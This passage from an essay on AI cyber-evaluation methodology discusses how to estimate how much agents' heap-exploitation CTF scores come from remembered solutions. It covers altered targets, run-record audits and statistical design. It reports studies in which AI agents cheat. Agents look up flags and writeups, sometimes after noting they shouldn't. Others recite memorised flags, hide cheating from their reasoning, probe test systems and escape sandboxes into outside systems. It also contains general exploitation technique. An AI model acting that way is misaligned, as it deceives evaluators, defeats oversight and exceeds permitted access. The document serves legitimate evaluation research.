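The challenges were also very easy, and none involved memory corruption. In some, the agent only had to run the supplied file, so scrambling its contents made no difference. The method would need some adjustment for C programs, since a compiler may delete inserted code that never runs, leaving the agent with nearly the original program. Because these families preserve the solution on purpose, they test whether an agent depends on how the code looks. To defeat solution recall, an evaluator has to change what the code does, as in the appointment book.

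### A different glibc version or allocator

An evaluator can often replace the glibc library file with a later version and keep the same program, menu and bug, because a program built for 2.31 normally runs on later versions too. How much of a remembered solution stops working depends on the version.

On glibc 2.32 or 2.33, the agent also needs a heap address because of safe-linking. From 2.34, it must also find something to overwrite other than the malloc hook, and the changes in 2.43 break more of the old methods. Testing several versions can show where an agent gets stuck. If it solves *notekeeper* on 2.33 and fails on 2.34, replacing the hook is probably the obstacle. Moving to an older version tends to break the numbers in a remembered solution, such as offsets, but leave its steps intact.

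A model can still rely on recalled techniques after most of these changes, because how2heap also covers newer glibc releases and players have written up many challenges for 2.35 and 2.39. An agent working on 2.39 may simply remember what people do on that version. The newest versions are better for preventing recall, since a model released before 2026 can have read very little about attacking 2.43. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) note in *ExploitGym* that Linux kernel exploits are similarly sensitive, and that a different version or configuration can require a new strategy.

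Published experiments do little to show how large the effect is for heap challenges. *Capture the Flags* and *Reveree* changed only the presentation or the source code, and ExploitGym switched defences on and off without varying the C library. Running one heap program against five glibc versions would take little effort and be more useful than another score on the original.

Replacing the allocator is a larger change. The allocator in musl, the C library of Alpine Linux, keeps most of its records away from the user's blocks, so a method that corrupts glibc's free lists fails. The agent would have to learn how musl groups blocks and when it reuses them. But players have published solutions to musl challenges too, and an exposure record for the altered target should include them.

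A newly written custom allocator is the strongest change in the table against remembered methods, because nobody has published attacks on it. Writing one takes expert time, and a careless version can make the challenge easier. A simple allocator with a linked list and no checks resembles the glibc of twenty years ago, and a model that knows the history will see what to do. The use-after-free can also be enough by itself. The program will still edit a deleted note's block after the allocator reuses it for another purpose, so an agent may be able to change the program's own data without touching any allocator records. If the test is about the allocator, the reused blocks should contain no data that would help an agent if changed.

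### A different set of defences

The evaluator can keep the allocator unchanged and alter the mitigations around it. For *notekeeper*, the evaluator might load the program's own code at a random address, or add a filter that stops the program from starting other programs. The published script ends by starting a command shell, so the filter blocks its last step, and the agent must get the flag another way.

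ExploitGym is the largest public test of this kind of change. Of its 898 bugs, 520 are in ordinary programs such as FFmpeg and OpenSSL, 185 are in V8 and 193 are in the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code, a description of the bug and an input that triggers it, but by default not the patch. The main runs had the defences switched off and a two-hour limit. Wang and colleagues then turned on standard defences, including address randomisation and V8's sandbox, which confines damage to the engine's own heap, and reran each model on the tasks it had solved.

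| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Four other models combined | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 |

The drop is steep, but as in *Reveree*, some of it is bad luck, because the team repeated only successes and gave each task one attempt. The drop also doesn't measure recall, because turning on a defence defeats a remembered exploit only if the exploit was written without that defence in place. A public exploit written for a fully defended kernel already gets past the defences, so it may work in either setting. Some agents got past the defences with known techniques, including published ways out of V8's sandbox.

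Wang and colleagues say that contamination from public exploits is less of a concern because complete solutions for every task "are not broadly available". They also blocked the open web, except for what agents need to install software. They instructed the judge, an AI agent that reads the whole record of a run, to reject any run that reproduces a known public exploit.

These precautions are useful but uneven. Some of the kernel tasks come from kernelCTF, a Google reward programme whose entries include a working exploit and a detailed writeup, so full solutions to those tasks are public. The team checked its judges against human reviewers on 58 runs, and one judge agreed with the humans every time. But the reviewers were deciding whether an attack used the intended bug, and a remembered exploit for that bug would use it too. The paper also does not compare bugs from before and after the models'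 cutoffs. The team restricted the V8 bugs to reports filed after 2024, but did so because the sandbox was on by default by then. In one case study, the bug was reported in October 2025, after GPT-5.4's cutoff. The agent turned a crash that occurred only in a debugging build into full code execution, but it no longer succeeded with the defences back on.

A defence can stop an agent even when it has no solution to remember. *Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?*, a poster by Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, reports tests of Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.3 on 28 binary exploitation challenges from contests held after both models' cutoffs. Each agent had up to three one-hour attempts per challenge. Two experienced reviewers read the failed runs and marked the last stage the agent completed in each.

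| Stage | Claude Code, all 28 | Codex CLI, all 28 | Claude Code, 7 heap | Codex CLI, 7 heap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the bug | 27 | 26 | 6 | 6 |
| Triggered it | 26 | 26 | 6 | 6 |
| Leaked an address | 15 | 18 | 1 | 3 |
| Built a primitive | 12 | 19 | 0 | 4 |
| Captured the flag | 11 | 16 | 0 | 2 |

Agents rarely had trouble finding the bug, but they mostly got stuck where address randomisation forced them to learn an address, and on the heap challenges they hardly got further. In some runs, an agent tried to take over the program without first learning an address, so it had no valid one to use. In others, triggering a heap bug damaged the allocator's records and made later steps fail, and the agent kept retrying without seeing why.

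Moving *notekeeper* to glibc 2.34 defeats the remembered script, but the exploit then also needs a heap address. Leaking an address is the stage where these agents most often failed on challenges they were unlikely to have seen. An agent with no memory of the 2021 writeup could therefore solve the original and fail the altered version, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole drop to recall.

Allowing two hours per attempt raised Claude Code's total from 11 to 16 and Codex CLI's from 16 to 23, though the hardest heap challenges stayed unsolved. On eight of the hardest challenges, showing an agent the logs of its own failed attempts raised the success rate per attempt from 2% to 26%. Fujiwara and colleagues conclude that any defence that adds an intermediate step hurts current agents disproportionately. Macaulay and colleagues' impression that models now handle standard heap challenges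 reliably is hard to reconcile with the better agent solving only two of the seven heap challenges. The difference may be because contest players helped their agents, or because these seven challenges were harder than standard. Newer models have also appeared since.

### Checking an altered target

Evaluators can't interpret a failure on an altered target until they have ruled out that the target is broken, impossible, or harder than the original. A success is easier to interpret if the old solution no longer works, so that is the first thing to test.

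The evaluator should run the published script against the altered target, and then run it again after making the repairs that any competent agent would make within minutes, such as correcting the menu text, the server address and the library distances. If the repaired script works, the change has defeated answer recall but not solution recall. A single failed run is not enough, because many heap attacks work only some of the time. If a script succeeds once in 16 attempts, the chance that it fails 50 times in a row is

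$$\left(\frac{15}{16}\right)^{50} \approx 0.04$$

so 50 failures make a success rate that high unlikely. The exposure record may list several writeups, and the test should cover each distinct approach among them. One team may have used the malloc hook and another something that still works on 2.34.

Next, somebody has to solve the altered target. An expert can write a script to do this, but the reference solution must run against the final version of the challenge, in the same container and over the same connection as the agent, and it should succeed nearly every time. Honarvar and colleagues could automate this step because their changes preserved the original solution, but they still had to drop several challenges, some because the supplied solution was faulty or wasn't a program. When the alteration is meant to break the old solution, an expert has to write a new one. ExploitGym has no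 known solution for many of its tasks, so some may be impossible, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. That uncertainty is tolerable when a benchmark ranks models on hundreds of bugs, but it would invalidate a comparison between one program and its altered copy.

The reference solver proves that one route exists, but not that it is the easiest. Rewriting a program can add a second bug, and agents look for extra bugs. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but used the intended bug for only 120 of them. In most of the mismatches the team examined, the agent had come across a more useful flaw nearby. After the first successful run on an altered *notekeeper*, a person should check which bug the agent used.

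Comparing the altered target's difficulty with the original's takes the most judgement. An expert can start by listing the stages each version requires, much as Fujiwara and colleagues did, and marking any that the alteration added. Human solvers who have seen neither version can then each attempt one of them, because solving one gives a head start on the other.

If the alteration added a stage, the evaluator may be able to remove it. An altered *notekeeper* on 2.34 could print a heap address when it starts, so that the agent no longer needs to find a leak to get past safe-linking. The published script would still fail. An agent that fails without the printed address and succeeds with it was probably stuck on the leak. If an agent solved the original but fails both altered versions, there are better grounds for suspecting that it solved the original from memory, although replacing the hook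 is also extra work.

Another way to measure the added difficulty is to make the same change to a program that no model can remember. The evaluator commissions a private twin of *notekeeper*, with a similar menu and the same kind of bug on glibc 2.31, and moves both programs to 2.34. Suppose the agent solves the original *notekeeper* in nine runs out of ten and the altered one in four, while its solves on the twin fall from six to four. The two solves lost on the twin are due to difficulty alone, so difficulty probably accounts for about two of the five lost on *notekeeper*, and recall is a plausible explanation for the other three. Ten runs per version are too few to settle this, and the comparison assumes that the twin is as hard as the original for someone who has never seen either. Building the twin takes about as much expert time as any other commissioned challenge, but the evaluator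 can reuse it with every later model as long as it stays private.

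## Reading run records to see where a solution came from

Altered targets and private twins can show how much an agent's score depends on a published solution, but they take expert time and show little about how the agent got the flag in a particular run. To find that out, the evaluator can read the run record, the log of reasoning, commands and outputs that the test software already keeps. Reading it works well for catching an agent that recited a flag or downloaded a writeup, but badly for catching one that remembered a plan and then carried it out.

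### Tracing a flag back to its source

For each captured flag, the evaluator can work through four steps:

1. Find the first place in the record where the correct flag appears. It may be in output from the target, in outside material such as a web page, or in the agent's own text.
2. Find the first step that really exploits the target. On *notekeeper*, that might be the moment the program first reveals an address it should have kept private. Reading the program's code or connecting to the server doesn't count.
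3. Check that the exploit produced the flag, by following the output back to the command behind it. An agent may crash the program early on and later find the flag in a stray file.
4. Give a person any run in which the flag first appears in the agent's text, no exploit comes before the flag, or the reviewers disagree.

The search in the first step should cover the agent's commands as well as the output, because an agent can type a remembered flag into a script that prints it, which makes the flag look like output. Agents also often create a dummy flag to test a script, which is harmless.

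*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* introduces CTF-ABACUS, a program that automates most of this procedure. The team collected 1,435 attempts by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 240 challenges from four public benchmarks, with a limit of $3 per attempt. CTF-ABACUS puts the commands and outputs in time order and uses a fixed rule to find where the flag first appears. Finding the first exploit takes judgement, so the team used two AI judges from different companies, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The judges had no reference solutions and assessed how far the agent had got in an attack.

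The agents recovered 1,056 flags. With Claude as the judge, the flags came from these sources (770 and 8 are worked out from the published figures):

| Source of the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The target, after an exploit | 770 | 72.9% |
| The agent's reasoning, which worked the flag out | 115 | 10.9% |
| The test environment, with no exploit before it | 151 | 14.3% |
| The model's memory | 9 | 0.9% |
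| Outside material | 8 | 0.8% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The share that followed an exploit ranged from 62% to 87% across the benchmarks. Much of the remainder did not involve memory. In 151 cases the flag was exposed, and the agent found it without attacking anything.

Human reviewers settled all 127 cases in which the flag first appeared in the agent's reasoning, deciding that the agent had worked out 115 flags and remembered nine. One of the nine came from DeepSeek V4 Pro on an InterCode-CTF challenge. The agent couldn't download the program it needed and found nothing useful on its own machine. It then described the challenge as well known and gave the correct flag.

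The 115 worked-out flags mostly complicate the analysis of other categories. In a cryptography or reverse engineering puzzle, an agent may be able to compute the flag by reasoning alone. In a heap challenge, the flag is normally on the server and can't be derived from the supplied program. If the correct flag for *notekeeper* first appeared in an agent's reasoning, the likely explanations would be answer recall or a leak in the test environment.

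Security researchers also judged a sample of 92 runs without seeing CTF-ABACUS's verdicts. They agreed with it on 93.5% of the flags it credited to an exploit and 86.7% of those it didn't, which fits 72 of 77 and 13 of 15. The second group is so small that the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. If five in every 77 of the 770 credited flags were misjudged, that would be about 50 errors, several times as many as the nine flags from memory.

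The team tried a simpler method, searching for suspicious keywords in the command that produced each flag. The search marked 28.2% of the flags that followed an exploit and 29.0% of those with no support, so it was useless for telling them apart. The same command may be ordinary analysis in one run and the discovery of an exposed flag in another, and only the steps before it show which.

### Binary exploitation and the model rankings

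The paper doesn't give the share of binary exploitation flags that followed an exploit. Its only breakdown of runs by category is by their shape, such as whether the agent made steady progress or kept going back. Shape depended about three times as strongly on the category as on the model, which is a good reason not to apply the overall 72.9% to heap challenges. The share could well be higher for them, since an agent can't compute the flag without attacking the server, but finding out would require running the audit on a set of heap challenges.

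Counting only flags that followed an exploit lowered every model's score by 17.4% to 22.6%. These must be percentage points, because removing 27.1% of the flags would lower the average score by 27.1% of its value, which is outside that range. The stricter score also excludes the 115 flags that agents worked out themselves, so part of the drop comes from discarding valid solutions.

The models' ranking changed too. The correlation between the old and new rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.60 overall, 0.88 on Cybench and −0.06 on challenges from Hack The Box, a training site for hackers. However, all six models lost similar amounts, so the ones that swapped places were probably already close together. The benchmark explained far more of the variation between runs than the model did. Someone comparing two models should therefore audit both on the same challenges,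 and a correction calculated on one benchmark won't transfer to another.

### Remembered solutions that look like real ones

The count of nine recalled flags out of 1,056 covers only the crudest kind of recall. CTF-ABACUS credits a run if an exploit came before the flag, so an agent that follows the *notekeeper* writeup from memory but writes and debugs its own script passes every step of the audit. Any of the 770 credited runs could have started from a remembered writeup without giving the judges or human reviewers a reason to object.

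*CyberEvolver* (2026), a project on agents that improve themselves as they work, ran into the same limit. Its developers checked successful runs for flags submitted before any real contact with the target, or flags that nothing in the earlier output supported. They found that agents usually spent many steps inspecting the target and revising their attempts. They also noted that even single attempts typically used hundreds of thousands of tokens, far more than reciting a flag would take. They think memorised answers are unlikely to be the main explanation for their results but concede that they can't rule out earlier exposure to writeups. The token count is evidence only against recall of the flag itself, because an agent that remembers a plan still uses many tokens to write and debug a script.

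The test in which Benkraouda and colleagues asked for flags without supplying the program can therefore show that a model had seen a challenge before, which run records can't. A model may be able to recite a flag and still carry out a complete attack during the run, and the record would show only the attack.

### What the agent writes about its own reasoning

An agent's explanations aren't enough to settle where a solution came from. A remark such as "I remember this one" is useful when it appears, but its absence means little. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied attempts to cheat on its cyber tests and reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that models often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the cheating action, because it decides for itself how much to write at each step.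 For two OpenAI models, AISI didn't have full access to the reasoning. When AISI asked the models afterwards what they had done, they didn't reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) studied shortcuts in tasks with no internet access. Among models that showed their reasoning, 72% of the shortcuts came with a stated reason, so a monitor that relied on such statements would miss the other 28%. Both studies concern shortcuts, which involve a visible decision. But an agent that remembers a heap technique and applies it has no particular reason to write down where the idea came from, so its reasoning is probably even less informative about recall.

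An agent may recognise a challenge without remembering its solution. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.8 spent some time on a reverse engineering puzzle, identified it as a challenge from a 2023 contest, and then downloaded the organisers' solution, which contained the flag. The model presumably wouldn't have downloaded the solution if it had remembered it. If an agent names the contest in its reasoning, that is a reason to read the rest of the record closely, but it doesn't show that the agent recalled the solution.

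### Listing what the agent knew and when

An evaluator can still look for traces of solution recall by listing the facts that the agent's script depends on and then finding where the agent learned each one. For *notekeeper*, the list might look like this:

| What the script depends on | Ordinary source in the record | Reason for suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| A deleted note can still be edited | The agent read the delete function or tried it | The agent uses the bug before looking for it |
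| The sizes of the notes | The agent tried several sizes or calculated them | The writeup's unusual sizes appear with no trial |
| Distances inside the library | The agent measured them in the supplied file | A value appears that the agent never measured |
| The order of the menu choices | The agent changed the order after failures | The first order is right and matches the writeup |

None of these signs is conclusive. A strong agent may read the code once and get the sizes right on the first attempt, and if it writes out little of its reasoning, the record may not show its calculations. Two solvers working separately may also choose the same steps because the bug leaves few options. The strongest evidence is a match in a detail that could easily have been different, such as an odd filler value or an unnecessary extra note. Even then, the evaluator should check that the detail doesn't come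 from how2heap or a common script template.

AI reviewers can do much of the comparison, especially if they have the writeup. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that its reviewers were much more reliable once they had the intended solutions. CAISI wanted to catch runs that departed from those solutions. To look for recall, the evaluator instead has to have the reviewer mark runs that match one particular writeup more closely than the challenge requires.

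Comparing the agent's run on *notekeeper* with its run on the private twin also helps. If the agent explores the twin for an hour before attacking but attacks *notekeeper* almost at once, memory is a plausible reason. If it explores both for about as long, anything it recalled was probably the general technique.

### Look-up leaves a trail

Look-up is easier to find in a record than memory is, but evaluators who have searched for it have reported very different rates.

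*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how CAISI searched its old logs in 2025. Three AI models read each log together with the score, the intended solution and a list of known kinds of cheating. Each model rated its confidence in its findings from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported those with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every successful case. On Cybench they confirmed four cases in which an agent had solved a challenge by finding its flag or a walkthrough online, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. These made up 0.3% of the logs, which implies a total of between 1,100 and 1,600 logs. CAISI describes the 0.3% as a lower bound. Every tested model also tried to guess flags on at least one challenge, but CAISI never saw a guess succeed.

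The *CTFusion* team gave the D-CIPHER agent a web search tool and reran it on NYU CTF Bench under otherwise identical conditions. Its success rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, which fits 68 and 130 solves out of 540. The team found 71 cases of cheating in the logs. The agent copied a flag in 63 of them and used a writeup in the other eight. In one case, it found the flags in software that accompanies the benchmark. If each of the 71 cases was a separate solve, they would account for the entire gain of 62.

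The team had instructed this agent to begin every challenge with a web search, and the prompt for binary exploitation included an example plan that began by researching "techniques and solutions". The result therefore doesn't show how often an agent would look for solutions unprompted. The search also wasn't a shortcut on *target_practice*, the easy binary exploitation problem, where the agent searched for common techniques, read a general tutorial and then found the weakness in the program itself. The version without web search also solved that problem.

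Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode ran the largest of these audits. They tested 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges with three different prompts, for a total of 1,518 runs. They excluded one model's 23 runs under one prompt because the model had mostly stopped without doing anything, and analysed the remaining 1,495. An AI judge read each record, and a pattern-matching program searched for anything the judge had missed, since the judge tended to overlook evidence in long records. The judge reconsidered any disagreements, and a person settled those that remained. When the prompt gave no instruction about cheating, 78 of the 210 captured flags (37.1%) came from runs that involved cheating, and 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once.

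| Audit | Agent's access to the web | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 2025 | Ordinary commands | A look-up that solved the challenge | 4 cases, 0.3% of all runs |
| *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, 2026 | No search tool | A flag that first appeared in outside material | 8 of 1,056 flags |
| *CTFusion*, 2026 | Search tool, with orders to use it first | A copied flag or a writeup the agent used | 71 cases |
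| Kouremetis and colleagues, 2026, no instruction | Search tools, optional | A search for the challenge's solution, or probing the test system, in a run that got the flag | 78 of 210 flags |

### Why the rates differ so much

CAISI's percentage is a share of all runs, including those that failed, while the 37.1% is a share of captured flags only. Dividing the 78 flags by all 506 runs without an instruction gives 15.4%, which is still about fifty times CAISI's figure.

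The definitions of cheating also differ. Kouremetis and colleagues counted a search as cheating if the query named the contest or asked for a writeup, whatever the search returned. CAISI counted only look-ups that solved the challenge. Some of the 78 flags may therefore come from agents that searched, found nothing useful and solved the challenge anyway. Others may come from agents that could have solved it without help. Claude Opus 4.8 captured 19 flags when given no instruction about cheating, only eight of them without cheating. When simply told not to cheat, it captured 20, all without cheating. The team describes the first score as inflated 2.4 times, which fairly describes those runs, but the model could clearly capture many more than eight flags without help.

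Access to a search tool probably made the biggest difference. The agents in the Dreadnode study had tools for searching the web and reading pages, and 161 of the 167 runs with cheating involved web search. Opus 4.8 tried to cheat in 65% of its runs in that study when it had no instruction. CAISI's agents had to reach the web through ordinary commands. The CTF-ABACUS runs also included Opus 4.8, but they used the standard D-CIPHER agent, which has no search tool, and all six models together produced only eight looked-up flags.

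Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that rules in other evaluations' prompts may have suppressed cheating. That can't explain the gap with CAISI, which says its models had no rule against looking up flags or walkthroughs on Cybench. Newer models may explain some of the gap, since only GPT-5 and o3, which CAISI describes as more recent and more capable, succeeded in its logs. But neither Dreadnode nor AISI found that more capable models cheated more often, and AISI thinks the details of a model's training matter a lot.

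GPT-5.4's results show how much the test conditions matter. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI's rate of attempted cheating for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%. In the Dreadnode study, the model tried to cheat in 56.5% of runs with no instruction, 30.4% with a standard one and 8.7% with a severe one.

None of the Dreadnode challenges involved binary exploitation, and 13 of the 23 were cryptography, so none of these rates should be used as estimates for heap exploitation. They do show that a score from agents with open web access is hard to interpret until someone has read the run records.

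Models also seem more likely to take shortcuts when a test is broken. The DeepSeek agent that recited a flag had failed to download its program, and in another CTF-ABACUS case Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target and fetched the organisers' writeup. In AISI's most striking case, a configuration error had made the test impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test systems. Evaluators should check that the target was working before drawing conclusions from a look-up.

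### Do instructions help?

Telling an agent not to cheat reduces look-up. In the Dreadnode study, the standard instruction was to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search for the flag or solution. The severe instruction included a list of forbidden actions, a warning that someone was monitoring the test, and a threat of automatic failure.

| Instruction | Runs with attempted cheating | Flags captured | Flags from runs with cheating | Challenges solved without cheating |
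|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 210 | 78 | 26.1% |
| Standard | 18.6% | 204 | 30 | 36.0% |
| Severe | 8.5% | 185 | 11 | 34.4% |

The share of challenges solved without cheating rose, probably because agents that would have searched early kept working instead. The instructions affected models differently, and each model attempted each challenge only once per prompt. The team estimates that chance alone could move a model's result by about four of the 23 challenges, so small differences between models are not meaningful.

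Under the severe instruction, eight models still captured flags in runs where they cheated. The number of runs with web searches fell from 161 to 25, but the number with probing of the test system rose from 15 to 20, and seven models probed it that hadn't before. One agent, built on Qwen 3.6 Plus, found a writeup, noted that it shouldn't read it and went back to the problem, but about eighty messages later it fetched the writeup and used it. A prompt is an easy extra precaution, but the evaluator still needs to restrict the network and read the records. For its cyber tests, CAISI now allows package installation and a list of approved sites. Even a closed network needs checking, since in July 2026 agents that OpenAI was running on an ExploitGym test got out of their isolated environment and broke into another company's systems.

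### Telling a model to ignore its training

An instruction not to look things up can be enforced because a violation leaves a command in the record, but an instruction not to remember is much harder to check. *CTFusion* tried an instruction of the second kind by adding a line to D-CIPHER's prompt that began "Do not use any pre-trained knowledge" and told the agent to rely on its own reasoning. The test used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench.

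| Model | Ordinary prompt | "No-cheat" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 26 of 180 | 17 of 180 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23 of 180 | 18 of 180 |
| Both | 49 of 360 (13.6%) | 35 of 360 (9.7%) |

The team takes the drop, 29% of the original score, as a sign that a significant part of the agent's success probably came from recalling or reconstructing known solutions. Treating the two sets of results as independent, the approximate 95% interval for the difference is

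$$0.039 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.136 \times 0.864}{360} + \frac{0.097 \times 0.903}{360}} \approx 0.039 \pm 0.047$$

or from about −1 to 9 percentage points, which includes zero. Since both versions attempted the same challenges, a paired comparison might give a narrower interval. It would need the results for each challenge, to see how many the agent solved only with the ordinary prompt and how many only with the other. The scores for the ordinary prompt also match those from the team's main experiment, so the team apparently didn't run that version again alongside the new one.

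Even a clear drop in score would have more than one explanation. A model has no obvious way to separate its memory of a particular writeup from everything else it learned in training, so an agent that took the instruction literally would have to ignore even what it knows about how malloc works. It might avoid a standard technique because it had read about it, or give up sooner, and its score would fall even if no writeup was involved. An agent might also keep using a remembered plan while writing reasoning that seems to derive the plan from the program.

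An evaluator who wants to use the instruction anyway can test it on private heap challenges that no model could have seen. If the agent's score falls as much on these as on published challenges, the instruction is interfering with its skill. If the score falls only on the published ones, recall becomes a better explanation, though the evaluator would still need enough challenges in each group to rule out chance. An unchanged score is harder to interpret, because the agent may have had nothing to recall or may have ignored the instruction.

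## Estimating the share due to recall and reporting it

An evaluator can't detect a silently remembered plan from run records, but can estimate how much remembered solutions add to a score by combining fresh and altered programs in one test. The test needs both exposed programs, whose solutions were public before the model's release, and fresh ones. The agent attempts each program in its original form and in a version altered so that the original solution fails. This extends the earlier comparison of *notekeeper* and its private twin to many programs.

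### Four scores and one subtraction

Suppose an agent attempts 60 exposed and 60 fresh heap challenges, each in both forms. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Original | Altered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed targets | 36 of 60 (60%) | 21 of 60 (35%) | 25 points |
| Fresh targets | 18 of 60 (30%) | 15 of 60 (25%) | 5 points |

Altering the fresh targets cost the agent 5 points. It had no solution to remember there, so those 5 points measure how much harder the alteration made the work. The exposed targets lost 25 points under the same kind of alteration. If $E$ and $F$ stand for the exposed and fresh scores, and the subscripts for original and altered, the estimated effect of recall is

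$$R = (E_o - E_a) - (F_o - F_a) = 25 - 5 = 20 \text{ points}$$

That is 12 of the 36 solves on exposed originals, or a third. Statisticians call this kind of estimate a difference in differences.

Either half of the test alone would have given a larger figure. An evaluator who ran only the original programs would see 60% success on the exposed ones and 30% on the unexposed ones, and might attribute all 30 points to recall. But the agent also did 10 points better on the altered exposed programs than on the altered unexposed ones. No remembered solution should work on altered programs, so the exposed programs were probably easier. Subtracting those 10 points from the 30 leaves the same 20.

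All four sets of runs should use the same agent, tools, spending limit and closed network, and no attempt should have access to notes from another. If the exposed originals keep their old flags, the estimate includes flags the model recited. If every challenge gets a new flag, the estimate covers only remembered scripts and steps, and the evaluator can count submissions of old flags separately. I would use new flags, because a recited flag is easy to spot and doesn't need a statistical estimate.

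### What has to be true for this to work

The main assumption is that, if the agent had remembered nothing, the alteration would have reduced its performance equally on the exposed and fresh programs, even if one group was harder than the other. Moving every program to glibc 2.34, for example, reduces performance more in a group where most solutions end by overwriting a malloc hook. The evaluator should therefore match the groups on glibc version, type of bug and the methods that solve them.

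"Equally" could mean equal in points or in proportion. The fresh score fell by a sixth, from 30% to 25%. If the exposed score would also have fallen by a sixth without recall, a score of 35% after the alteration implies 42% before it, and recall accounts for 18 points instead of 20. The difference is small here, but it would be larger if the alteration were severe. If the fresh score had fallen from 30% to 15%, subtraction would attribute 10 points to recall, while the proportional method would imply an exposed score of 70% without recall, 10 points above the agent's actual score. An evaluator should choose one method in advance and use alterations that lower fresh scores only slightly.

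The fresh targets must also have no leaked solutions. If solutions to a fifth of them had leaked, and the agent remembered those as well as it remembered the solutions to the exposed targets, the drop on fresh targets would be 9 points and the estimate would shrink from 20 points to 16.

A third problem is that memory of the original solution can still affect the agent's work on the altered target, which can bias the estimate in either direction. If part of the remembered solution still works, the agent benefits from it and the estimate is too low. But an agent that spends most of its budget trying to overwrite a hook that glibc no longer calls may do worse than one that never read the writeup. The drop in performance then includes the harm done by the outdated memory as well as the loss of its help, so the estimate is too high. Reading a sample of failed runs on altered targets should show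 how often agents try the old solution.

### How many targets it takes

The example's 20 points are less certain than they look. If the four scores came from separate sets of 60 programs, the approximate 95% interval would be

$$0.20 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.35 \times 0.65 + 0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.25 \times 0.75}{60}} \approx 0.20 \pm 0.24$$

or about −4 to 44 points. With 240 programs, the evaluator couldn't rule out that recall had no effect. The estimate is so noisy because it combines four scores, each with its own error.

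The standard error here is 12 points. Reducing it to 5, for an interval of about 10 points either way, would take

$$\frac{0.865}{0.05^2} \approx 350$$

targets per cell, where 0.865 is the sum on top of the fraction above. Nobody has a collection of heap challenges that large. CTF-Dojo had 163 binary exploitation challenges in total, including those that attack the stack, and the IEEE poster on where agents fail had seven recent heap challenges.

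Pairing helps a good deal. Because the agent attempts both forms of the same program, the evaluator can compare the two results program by program, and a program that is simply hard or easy no longer adds noise. Let $b$ be the share of a group's programs that the agent solved only in the original form and $c$ the share that it solved only in the altered form. The drop for that group is $b - c$, and its variance is

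$$\frac{b + c - (b - c)^2}{n}$$

Suppose the agent solved 18 exposed programs only in the original form and 3 only when altered, and that the corresponding numbers for the fresh programs were 6 and 3. The scores are the same as before, but the interval is now 20 ± 17 points, or about 3 to 37. With the same proportions but 20 programs in each group, which is closer to what most evaluators can manage, the interval would run from about −9 to 49. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take about 175 programs per group, and it would still take 94 if the agent never solved an altered program after failing the original.

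The saving depends on the agent attempting both forms of every program, including those it failed the first time. If it reruns only the programs it succeeded on, its score can only fall, which was the problem in *Reveree*.

### Why more attempts don't replace more targets

Attempts are cheaper than targets, so it is tempting to run each program five times and count 300 results per cell. But five attempts at one program resemble each other, because they face the same bug and the same model either knows the relevant trick or doesn't. If $m$ is the number of attempts per target and $\rho$ is the correlation between two attempts at the same target, then $n$ targets are worth about

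$$\frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent results. With 60 targets, five attempts each and a correlation of 0.6, the 300 results are worth about 88, and no number of further attempts could raise that above 100.

Repeated attempts are more useful in a paired test. They give a steadier solve rate for each form of each program, and subtracting one rate from the other cancels the program's own difficulty. The safest procedure is to average the attempts on each form, calculate one drop per program, and base the interval on how much the drops vary across programs. Programs from the same contest or author may not be independent either.

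Published trial counts can overstate the amount of independent evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports a test on Firefox. (A system card is a developer's account of a model's tests and risks.) Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Claude Opus 5. The trials were five attempts at each of 50 categories of crash. If all 250 were independent, the 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 would be about 95% to 99%. If they amounted to only 50 independent results, it would start at about 90%. The number of independent results may be even lower, because the model had to survey the available crashes and choose one to develop, so trials that started from different categories may have ended with the same bug.

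The gap between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 is far too large for this to cast doubt on it. But an evaluator looking for a 5- or 10-point effect of recall can't treat trials as if they were separate targets.

### Which recall the estimate captures

The subtraction measures solution recall, plus any answer recall the evaluator allows by keeping old flags or accepting old scripts. Both kinds of recall help an agent only on exposed originals, so they raise one of the four scores.

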